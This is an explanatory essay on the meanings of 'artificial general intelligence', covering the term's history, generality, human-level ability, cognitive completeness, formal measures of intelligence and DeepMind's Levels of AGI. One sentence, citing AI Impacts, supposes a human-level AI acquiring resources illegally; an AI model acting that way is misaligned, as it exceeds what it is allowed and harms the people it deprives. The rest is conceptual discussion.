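# What "AGI" means: generality, human-level ability and cognitive completeness

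## Where did the term "AGI" come from, and what three things does it now name?

People who use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) roughly agree that it means artificial intelligence that can do more than one kind of thing. Beyond that, they may mean a system that works across many kinds of problem, one that performs about as well as humans do, or one that has all the main faculties of the human mind. One term was enough while humans were the only example of all three, but now it causes confusion. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with its model GPT-6 Astra. On some older definitions AGI came several years ago, as Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while on others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

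### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland drafted for a talk in 1997. He argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted fighting senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit, and a military that could build and run itself might expand so fast that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first. With this worry in mind, he defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can replace a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, for example in managing a mine or planning a battle. He did not much care whether such a system resembled a brain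 on the inside.

The people who made the term popular had not read Gubrud. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends by email for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the phrase but took it because the other suggestions were worse. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

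Accounts of the term's origin differ in small ways that don't affect its meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion of the term to 2001. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly and gives the date as 2002.

The term's purpose is clearer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who felt their field had narrowed. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, had beaten Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. Goertzel and his colleagues called systems built for one task or a small family of tasks "narrow AI", a label Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from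 the futurist Ray Kurzweil. "AGI" referred instead to the field's original ambition.

Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, regards "AGI" as having been a pejorative, because it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. She has a point about the history, since some of the "narrow" work on games later helped advance machine intelligence. But the dispute shows that "AGI" named a research programme, which doesn't need a criterion for when its goal has been reached.

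### The definition of 2007

Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) popularized the term. In the preface, the editors concede that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term". They define an AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created.

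The preface's definition sets at least three requirements. Breadth is how many kinds of problem a system can handle, learning is its ability to handle new ones later, and autonomy is how far it directs itself. A system can have some of these without the others. A program with ten thousand skills and no way to acquire more would have breadth without learning, and one that could answer questions on every subject but did nothing until asked would have breadth with very little autonomy. The preface gives no rule for such cases, and it leaves open how much variety counts as "a variety" and what degree of self-control is "reasonable".

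The editors deliberately left humans out of this definition. Workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence" had begun to appear while they were preparing the book, and they argued that "AGI" was the better term. They pointed out that human competence varies a great deal between kinds of task, so it is hard to say what "human level" would mean for a machine that works nothing like a person. Unlike Gubrud's definition, which used the human brain as a standard, theirs contrasts AGI with chess programs and diagnostic software and sets no required level of performance.

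People do come back in the book's opening chapter, though in a different role. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, list five abilities that a system should have if it is to resemble human general intelligence:

- solving problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that a human can;
- most probably, solving some particular kinds of problem with special efficiency;
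- using its general and its specialized abilities together;
- learning from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- getting better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them.

The list uses humans as a model of how an intelligence might be organized, and none of its items is a score to match. The authors acknowledge that the whole list may be a little too anthropomorphic.

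In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe intelligence more simply as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. This description, too, sets no human threshold. By contrast, Stanford HAI's current entry, *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, refers to "general, human-level (or beyond) ability" across a wide range of tasks. That phrase combines generality, which the 2007 editors wanted, with human-level ability, which they were trying to keep out.

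### Three properties

**Generality** is the breadth of different problems a system can handle or learn to handle, including ones it wasn't built for, whatever its level of skill. For example, a six-year-old can pick up a card game, hunt for a lost shoe, follow a story and learn a second language. The child does most of these things worse than an adult would, but nobody would call the child a specialist. In the Scientific American article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes young children as fast and flexible learners but poor long-term planners. She takes this as evidence that different cognitive abilities trade off against each other, and doubts that "general intelligence" names anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, distinguishes general intelligence from human-level intelligence in his entry *General intelligence*.

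**Human-level ability** is performance about equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. A chess engine beats every human alive but is not general, and a pocket calculator, to take Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. Anyone who uses "human-level" therefore needs to say which tasks and which people they mean.

The person or group in that comparison is the *reference human*. It might be a median adult, a working professional or the best expert in the world, and the choice can change whether a system counts as human-level. A program that knows more tax law than most adults but less than any tax lawyer is above human level compared with the median adult and below it compared with a tax lawyer, so people can agree on what the program knows and still disagree about whether it is human-level. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of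 adults with at least an upper secondary education. The six-year-old has very general abilities but would presumably fall below that sample's median on nearly everything.

**Cognitive completeness** means having every main faculty of human cognition, such as perception, reasoning, memory and learning. A doctor who can't form new memories after a brain injury lacks one of these faculties. She may keep her vocabulary and much of her medical knowledge, and may still outdo most of her colleagues in a short conversation about a difficult case, but an hour later she has forgotten the patient. A written exam might well miss this because it tests only what she already knew. People with brain damage also sometimes lose the ability to speak or understand words, Musser notes, but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

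However, requiring only a trace of each faculty is a weak standard. A system that retained new information for ninety seconds would, strictly speaking, have a memory. Many people seem to also want an AGI's faculties to be balanced roughly as they are in humans. *Proportional cognitive completeness* is a descriptive label (not an established term) for having every main faculty, with none far weaker, relative to the others, than it is in humans.

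### Profiles and jaggedness

A *capability profile* reports a system's scores on many abilities separately, so it shows how balanced those abilities are, which a single score cannot. Burnell and colleagues propose building theirs by giving people and machines the same tasks and calculating, for each faculty, the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

A hypothetical system might outperform 99% of people in perception, reasoning, knowledge and language, but only 2% in learning. Its average would be 79.6, which looks well above human level. A second system might outperform 30% of people in all five areas. Its average would be far lower and it would be below the human median in every area, but it would have no severe weakness like the first system's in learning. People who care about human-level ability in most areas will prefer the first system, while those who care about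 balance across areas will prefer the second. Neither set of scores establishes how general the systems are, because scores on known tasks don't show how either system would handle a new kind of problem.

The first system shows *jaggedness*, meaning that its abilities are far more uneven than a human's, with some very strong and others very weak. Humans are uneven too, and an accountant may be very bad at reading faces. A system is therefore jagged only if its abilities vary more than a person's do, and checking this again requires data on people.

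### Consciousness and superintelligence

None of the three properties is consciousness. Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel called AGI. Goertzel avoided that term partly because philosophers already knew it as John Searle's name for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be conscious. The early literature was not entirely consistent on this. Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter describes a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", but the definition in the preface does not include them.

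Superintelligence is ability far above the human level, and a system could reach it in one domain without being general. People often confuse it with AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the website of Marine Corps University, introduces "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for the same thing, then equates AGI with strong AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean either superintelligence or something like having a soul.

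### Hassabis's definition

The published idea closest to proportional cognitive completeness comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At Davos in 2025, he defined AGI as a system that exhibits "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have", according to the transcript in DebateUS's *What is Artificial General Intelligence?*. "And I mean all," he added in an interview reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. A Taipei Times columnist (2025) contrasted his definition, thinking like a human in all respects, with Elon Musk's, being smarter than the smartest person. The gaps Hassabis lists are mostly in cognitive faculties. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he named continuous learning, learning from a few examples, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning.

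He justified this definition at Davos by saying that we could only know a system was truly general if it had everything humans have. He argued that the brain, as far as we understand it, is a kind of Turing machine, an abstract device that can compute anything computable, so a system that reproduced all the brain's capabilities would probably be general too. That last step is weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory is also equivalent to a Turing machine, and we can infer very little from that about which problems it will solve in an afternoon. This objection doesn't apply to the more modest claim that human faculties are the only example of broad competence we have.

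The definition also involves a level of ability. When asked how AGI differs from superintelligence, Hassabis proposed testing whether a system could come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or invent a game as elegant as Go. Almost no human could do either, so "all the capabilities that humans have" must then mean what the species can do at its best. Burnell and colleagues, at the same company, use nearly the same phrase but measure against a broad sample of educated adults.

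Hassabis comes close to the idea of proportion when he complains that current systems are uneven. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that they are "not consistent across the board" and that one would want consistency from an AGI. *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas where AGI systems can't match real intelligence*, a second-hand summary, reports him saying that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness" and that a human expert in mathematics would not get an easy sum wrong. But that example concerns unevenness within a single ability. A machine could stop making elementary arithmetic errors without gaining a lasting memory, or the reverse.

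## What counts as generality, and do humans have it?

Defining generality as the breadth of problems a system can handle or learn to handle leaves open how to measure breadth. Researchers have tried comparing a system with a less general one, averaging its performance over every possible environment, and measuring how efficiently it learns. These methods can rank the same system very differently, and by some of them humans do not count as general.

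### Comparison with a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky's *General intelligence* compares humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human who looks at the two can imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans also build skyscrapers and launch space probes, which our distant ancestors didn't do, so evolution can't have given us a separate instinct for each. Chimpanzees share most of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours, yet they learn far fewer kinds of thing. Yudkowsky infers that some set of factors in the human brain lets us learn a huge variety of domains. He calls this capacity general intelligence, or more fully "significantly more generally applicable intelligence than chimpanzees".

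On this account, generality comes in degrees and has no maximum. Humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively much easier, so we are not perfectly general. An AI that could rewrite its own code might be more general than we are.

Yudkowsky warns against equating generality with human-level ability. Humans are the only species we know of with such general intelligence, so we have only seen the two together. But evolution also gave humans specialized adaptations for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without those adaptations might be weaker than ours overall and still learn a very wide range of things.

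Yudkowsky explains such breadth by arguing that tasks that look unrelated share hidden subproblems. Captaining a ship and working as a smith, for example, both require controlling one's movements in real time and correcting errors, though an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between them. If many tasks overlap like this, a few improvements to the brain could make a species better at all of them at once. Yudkowsky admits the example is hugely oversimplified.

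The weakness of the comparative account is that nobody can put a number on generality. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality. Its examples are pairs that differ widely in generality. Deep Blue could play only chess, while a variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo also played excellent chess and did well at Atari video games. We don't need a number to rank those two, but we probably would to rank two modern AI systems with different strengths.

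### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg, who suggested the term "AGI", and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence. From what psychologists' definitions had in common, they derived their own: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part mathematically.

An agent, in their framework, receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Chess can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The agent's universal intelligence is:

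$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
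- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the weighted sum of the agent's rewards over all the environments.

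For example, an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 12-bit description has a weight of 1/4,096, so success in the simpler one counts four times as much.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked what comes next in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that make the simpler guess to score higher on average.

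This is the most disputable step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But even 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

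Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because finding $K(\mu)$ means finding the shortest program that produces a certain output. That requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. One can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions without ever being sure of having the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and try to turn it into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had presented it as a definition, and they pointed out that mathematicians also define randomness in a way that no finite set of tests can fully check.

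They could rank some agents without calculating exact values. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

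Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would rank on their measure of universal intelligence. They suggest that we may not score that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specializes in processing signals from our own sense organs.

### Efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks measuring performance is a mistake, no matter how many tasks are included. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores situations along with good responses and, given a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game while barely generalizing.

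His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. Of two systems that start with similar priors and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The definition also accounts for generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far the test situations differ from the practice ones.

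Chollet's formal model separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Chollet says that if an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as code, the code is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. The intelligence was in the engineer, who could have done the same for many other problems.

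To compare people and machines fairly, then, we have to give them the same starting point. Chollet proposes tests that assume only what infants seem to know from birth: that the world contains objects, that some of these are agents with goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The tests exclude words and learned symbols such as arrows. He designed the ARC benchmark this way, and a later version, ARC-AGI-3, features in disputes over whether AGI has arrived.

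A hypothetical machine shows how far Chollet's definition can diverge from Legg and Hutter's. Its builders have stored a table of the best moves for every situation likely to arise in the ten million simplest environments. The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula add up to no more than 1, so a long enough finite list of environments accounts for nearly all of the total, and a machine with a big enough table would score close to the maximum. On Chollet's definition the same machine would score close to zero, since all its skill is built in and it can't acquire more. Yudkowsky's comparison would presumably put it below a chimpanzee, which can learn things that nobody built in. A toddler would score lower than the machine on Legg and Hutter's measure, since she would collect little reward in most of those abstract environments, but higher on Chollet's, since she can learn to use a spoon after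 fairly little practice.

Nobody could build that table, so Legg and Hutter might reasonably ignore it. But developers can get closer to it by adding built-in knowledge and training data, which is Chollet's complaint.

### Trained tasks and new ones

People use "general" for a system that can do many tasks and for one that can learn tasks its developers never specified. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, argues that both are necessary. He says a system that can adapt to an open environment, where the future may not resemble the past, can learn to do a wide range of tasks, but a system can do a wide range of tasks without learning anything, because programmers may have specified how to do them. He concludes that typical machine learning systems show intelligence only during training.

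*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on those three routes, and anyone who timed them only there would then conclude that she was the better navigator. They would have to send both women somewhere new to find out that Beth is better.

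It can be hard to find a task that is new to an AI system. If its training data covers most of what people write about, it has met something similar to almost any task a tester might think of. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't solve this. Chollet notes that if developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare for each one, so even a benchmark with many tasks measures skill rather than generality. He proposes using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

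Developers can train a large language model to do a huge variety of tasks, which makes the training process very general. The finished model can easily be much less general, because training on many tasks doesn't ensure that it can learn an unfamiliar one while someone is using it.

### The argument that humans are not general

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks it is easy to prove that humans are not general intelligences. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), earlier titled *Human ≠ AGI*, he defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that humans don't meet this definition because machines can learn some tasks that no unaided human can, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes. AGI in his sense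 would have every ability that any agent could learn, and he accepts that this makes it the same thing as superintelligence.

Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines cutting them and inserting a device that shuffles their signals in a random but fixed way. All the information would still arrive, but he is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if this were done in infancy. The visual cortex has mostly local connections, which suit an image whose neighbouring points arrive next to each other. If LeCun is right, even our ability to learn to see depends on visual signals arriving in a particular arrangement.

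Chollet lists more ordinary failures. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but very bad at finding the longest one, where they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three and effectively cannot do it in four. He compares this to physical fitness, since a very fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive long on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is therefore general only in a limited sense. Chollet thinks AI researchers should aim for that limited kind of generality, because human tasks are the only range we know how to assess.

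*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, rejects this compromise and regards "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction in terms. It argues that people define generality by what humans can do and then admire humans for having it. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who is good at chess only by human standards and plays far worse than programs that are not particularly difficult to write. The paper says that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

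The chess example is weaker than it looks because it shows only that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, while generality concerns how many things people can learn. Someone who loses to a chess program can also learn to cook, drive and speak Norwegian. LeCun's shuffled-nerve example is more relevant because it involves something humans could not learn to do well.

Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They compare the brain to a Turing machine, as Hassabis also did at Davos, and argue that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues seem right to answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

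Goldfeder and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that nothing could be universally general. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But this average gives every problem equal weight. Chollet points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not evenly distributed, and Legg and Hutter's formula explicitly gives more weight to simple environments. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. If Yudkowsky is right that tasks have many subproblems in common, learning one task reduces the energy needed to learn the next.

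### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the most formal version of the argument. In his framework, the statement "system A is AGI" is incomplete. A complete statement has the form

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a family of tasks, $\mu$ is a probability distribution over them (unlike in Legg and Hutter's formula, where $\mu$ is an environment), $\Pi$ is the way of scoring performance and $B$ is a budget of resources such as computing power and time. To qualify, a system has to satisfy nine axioms. The one for breadth requires it to reach a set score on a task drawn at random from $\mu$, with at least a set probability. Others cover learning within a task, transfer from earlier tasks, and robustness.

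Majumdar then proves that a system can satisfy the definition under one distribution and fail it under another. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.3 on household repairs, while a second scores 0.6 on both. The first system averages 0.84 if 90% of the tasks are written but only 0.36 if 90% are repairs, while the second averages 0.6 either way. A further theorem shows that the highest average score that can be guaranteed for a system across every possible distribution of the same tasks is its score on its worst task, which for the first system is 0.3.

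These theorems are sound but less surprising than the paper's language suggests, since any average depends on what is being averaged. The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's AGI status, but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, a system that never fails under the original distribution would still pass after a 4% shift towards tasks it can't do. A tiny change could disqualify only a system that was already close to the 5% limit.

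Finally, Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely, even when a system tries to certify itself. This rules out a perfect checker that works for every possible program, but the same is true of simpler questions, such as whether a program will ever crash, and engineers still test for crashes.

### Does the argument affect the comparison with chimpanzees?

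Together these arguments show that humans are not universally general, which Yudkowsky had already accepted. His example is a long random string and its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is practically impossible to reverse. A tiny program with the string stored inside it can output the string that produced the hash, while a far more intelligent system that has to compute the string from the hash cannot. So no system is perfectly general, but he calls it a fallacy to conclude that humans' ability to learn so much more than chimpanzees is unremarkable.

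Goldfeder and colleagues do not really deny the comparative claim. They say that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Most of their disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether that should be called "general", and ordinary usage supports him, since a general hospital doesn't treat every disease. Yampolskiy's examples even support the comparative claim. For instance, humans can't recover passwords from typing sounds themselves, but they worked out how to build machines that can.

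Majumdar's point still applies to the comparative account. One animal outperforms another under every distribution of tasks only if it does at least as well on every task, and humans do worse than chimpanzees, dogs or dolphins on some tasks. Yampolskiy observes that different species are general in overlapping sets of domains, and that the human set doesn't contain all the others. So the claim that humans are more general than chimpanzees also needs a stated range of tasks.

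Yudkowsky's range is roughly the domains that evolution did not prepare us for. This is a sensible choice because it excludes most of the tasks at which animals outperform humans. A dog's sense of smell and a bat's echolocation, for example, are inherited, so they count as priors in Chollet's terms. In the remaining domains, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is so large that almost any reasonable mix of unfamiliar tasks would show it. There is no such margin between two AI systems with different strengths, so the choice of tasks may determine which one is rated more general.

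### Is a PhD holder more general than a child?

In a discussion on an AI forum, one commenter argued that someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and that humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general. Even a mouse predicts what it is about to sense, reacts in real time and learns from its mistakes, so on this view it is a general intelligence, though not a very smart one. This contradicts Yudkowsky. The commenter later allowed that human culture, which lets people build on what earlier generations learned, might be a real step up in generality.

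In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) define generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty, because an agent with limited resources can't succeed at everything. They measure capability separately. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder would be more general than one that solves half the tasks at every level up to 10, but the second would be more capable. When they applied their measures to humans, other animals and AI systems, they found that generality and capability don't always go together in individuals.

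So a child could in principle be as general as a PhD holder, depending on how long she has to learn. Legg and Hutter raise this issue when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and whether an agent must manage a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. A physicist can learn a new proof in an afternoon and a six-year-old can't, but in twenty years the six-year-old may have learned that proof or almost anything else. The physicist can probably learn a wider range of things in an afternoon, so the forum argument is convincing only over the longer period. The time allowed also affects how general a model is if it can take on an unfamiliar job only after its developers have spent three months retraining it.

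## What does "human-level" measure, and against which humans?

To check a claim that a system is human-level, we need to know which humans it is compared with, which tasks it is tested on, what share of them it has to pass, and how much time, money, equipment and supervision it gets.

Suppose a program translates Korean contracts into English about as well as an average legal translator. If it costs a hundredth as much, a law firm might prefer it even if it were slightly worse. But the translator's job may also include calling the client to ask what a clause was supposed to mean, which the program can't do. Whether the program is "human-level" then depends on how we choose to compare it with the translator, and learning more about the program wouldn't settle the question.

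### Variants of human-level AI

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and lists cost among the things this leaves unclear. An AI that did a person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in a sense, but no employer would want it. AI Impacts thinks human-level ability at any cost is the relevant idea for asking how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might acquire resources illegally. Human-level ability at human cost is the relevant idea for asking when AI will replace workers or make the economy grow very fast.

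The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which human characteristics count. People usually mean the skills that employers pay for, and hardly anyone requires an AI to look like a person. Sometimes people mean a much smaller set of skills, such as those needed for AI research.

It is also unclear what counts as reproducing a skill. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser, with haircuts that are very cheap but slightly worse in some respects. If this doesn't count as human-level, AI could replace all human workers without being human-level. If it does count, we need to say how much worse the haircuts can get. It isn't enough for buyers to prefer the machine's product, since they already prefer the products of many machines that nobody would call human-level.

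The required share of tasks raises a similar problem. Some diners might always insist on a human waiter. AI Impacts points out that this would make little difference, so a definition that requires AI to replace people in every useful job is too strict. It doesn't propose a lower share. The last item is availability, which covers whether someone must have built the AI and whether it must be on sale somewhere at a reasonable price.

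The share of human skills a system must match matters because an AI's skills improve at different rates. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observes that a human-level AI built at that time would have been much better than humans at arithmetic. By the time a system acquires its last human skill, it will probably be far better than people at most of the others. A system that is "at least human-level" at everything would therefore be extremely superhuman in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts considers a weaker standard, "competitive with a human", under which a system could make up for missing skills with strengths elsewhere. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman by that standard. AI Impacts keeps the stricter meaning and warns that the effects people predict from human-level AI may arrive before an AI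 meets that definition.

### Three definitions compared

For a survey of AI experts in 2014, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined a "high-level machine intelligence" as one that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", as quoted in the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms because respondents might associate them with particular groups or opinions.

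OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind give a more detailed definition, using a scale called "Levels of AGI". They consider the "Competent AGI" level closest to many earlier ideas of AGI.

| | High-level machine intelligence | OpenAI's charter | Competent AGI |
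|---|---|---|---|
| Reference human | "A typical human" | "Humans" | The median adult among those who have the skill |
| Tasks | Human professions | Economically valuable work | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
| Conditions | None stated | High autonomy; no limit on cost or time | Real-world use not required; no limit on cost or time |
| Share of tasks | Most | Most | Most, with no exact figure |

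All three definitions use "most" without specifying a number or how to count. The method of counting can change whether a system qualifies. A system might be able to do most occupations but only a minority of the work, if most people work in the occupations it can't do.

It is unclear whom Müller and Bostrom mean by a typical human. A typical human would be very bad at surgery, so if we read the definition literally, a machine could qualify in surgery while being just as bad. They presumably meant a typical surgeon, which is a much higher standard. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 also changed the meaning of their term. These surveys define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. This definition replaces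 "most" with "every" and "at least as well" with "better", and adds a cost condition, so a forecast for one definition can't be used as a forecast for the other.

The charter's "outperform humans" could refer to average workers or to the best ones. Morris and colleagues match it to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile. They object to the charter's use of economic value as a measure, because some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also argue that the charter's wording seems to require people to use the system for work, when law or custom might prevent them from using a capable one.

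Finally, much economically valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work in its definition, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, since a company can drop research for many reasons.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, including Shane Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI before writing their own. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone uses it, and should cover both generality and performance. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't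 yet good enough for its breadth to count.

Their scale therefore has two axes. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance, and is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The scale also has a Level 0, below those in the table, for things that aren't AI, such as calculator software.

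| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
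| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None |

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform at a higher level on some. Morris and colleagues judged that, as of September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". These ratings were approximate because no standard set of tasks existed to test the chatbots on, and the models are now three years old. A later version of the paper renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

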